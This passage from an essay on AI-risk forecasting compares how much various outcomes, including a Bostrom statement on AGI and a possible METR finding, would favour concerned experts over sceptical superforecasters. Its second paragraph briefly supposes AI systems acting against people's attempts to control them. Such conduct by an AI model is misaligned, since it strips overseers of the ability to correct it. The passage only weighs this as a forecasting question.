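Some results give almost no evidence about which side to believe. In the 2023 debate, the concerned group gave a 65% chance that AI would reliably write 10,000 lines of faultless code by 2030, and the sceptics gave 70%, so either answer would leave their records nearly equal. The question about Bostrom could matter more. The 2022 experts gave a 9% chance that he would affirm that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, while a "no" would favour the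 superforecasters by only 1.09 to one. But even a "yes" would mainly show that the experts were right about the speed of progress, because the two groups remained far apart on extinction even when both assumed that AGI had arrived.

Questions about what AI systems will do when people try to control them should be more informative, because they are closer to what the two sides disagree about. Based on the groups' median forecasts, a positive METR finding would favour the concerned by 25 to one, and no such finding by the end of 2030 would favour the sceptics by about 1.3 to one. These ratios assume that everyone was forecasting the same event. If METR's finding were the artificial kind that Blake expected, he could accept it and still see no reason to worry.
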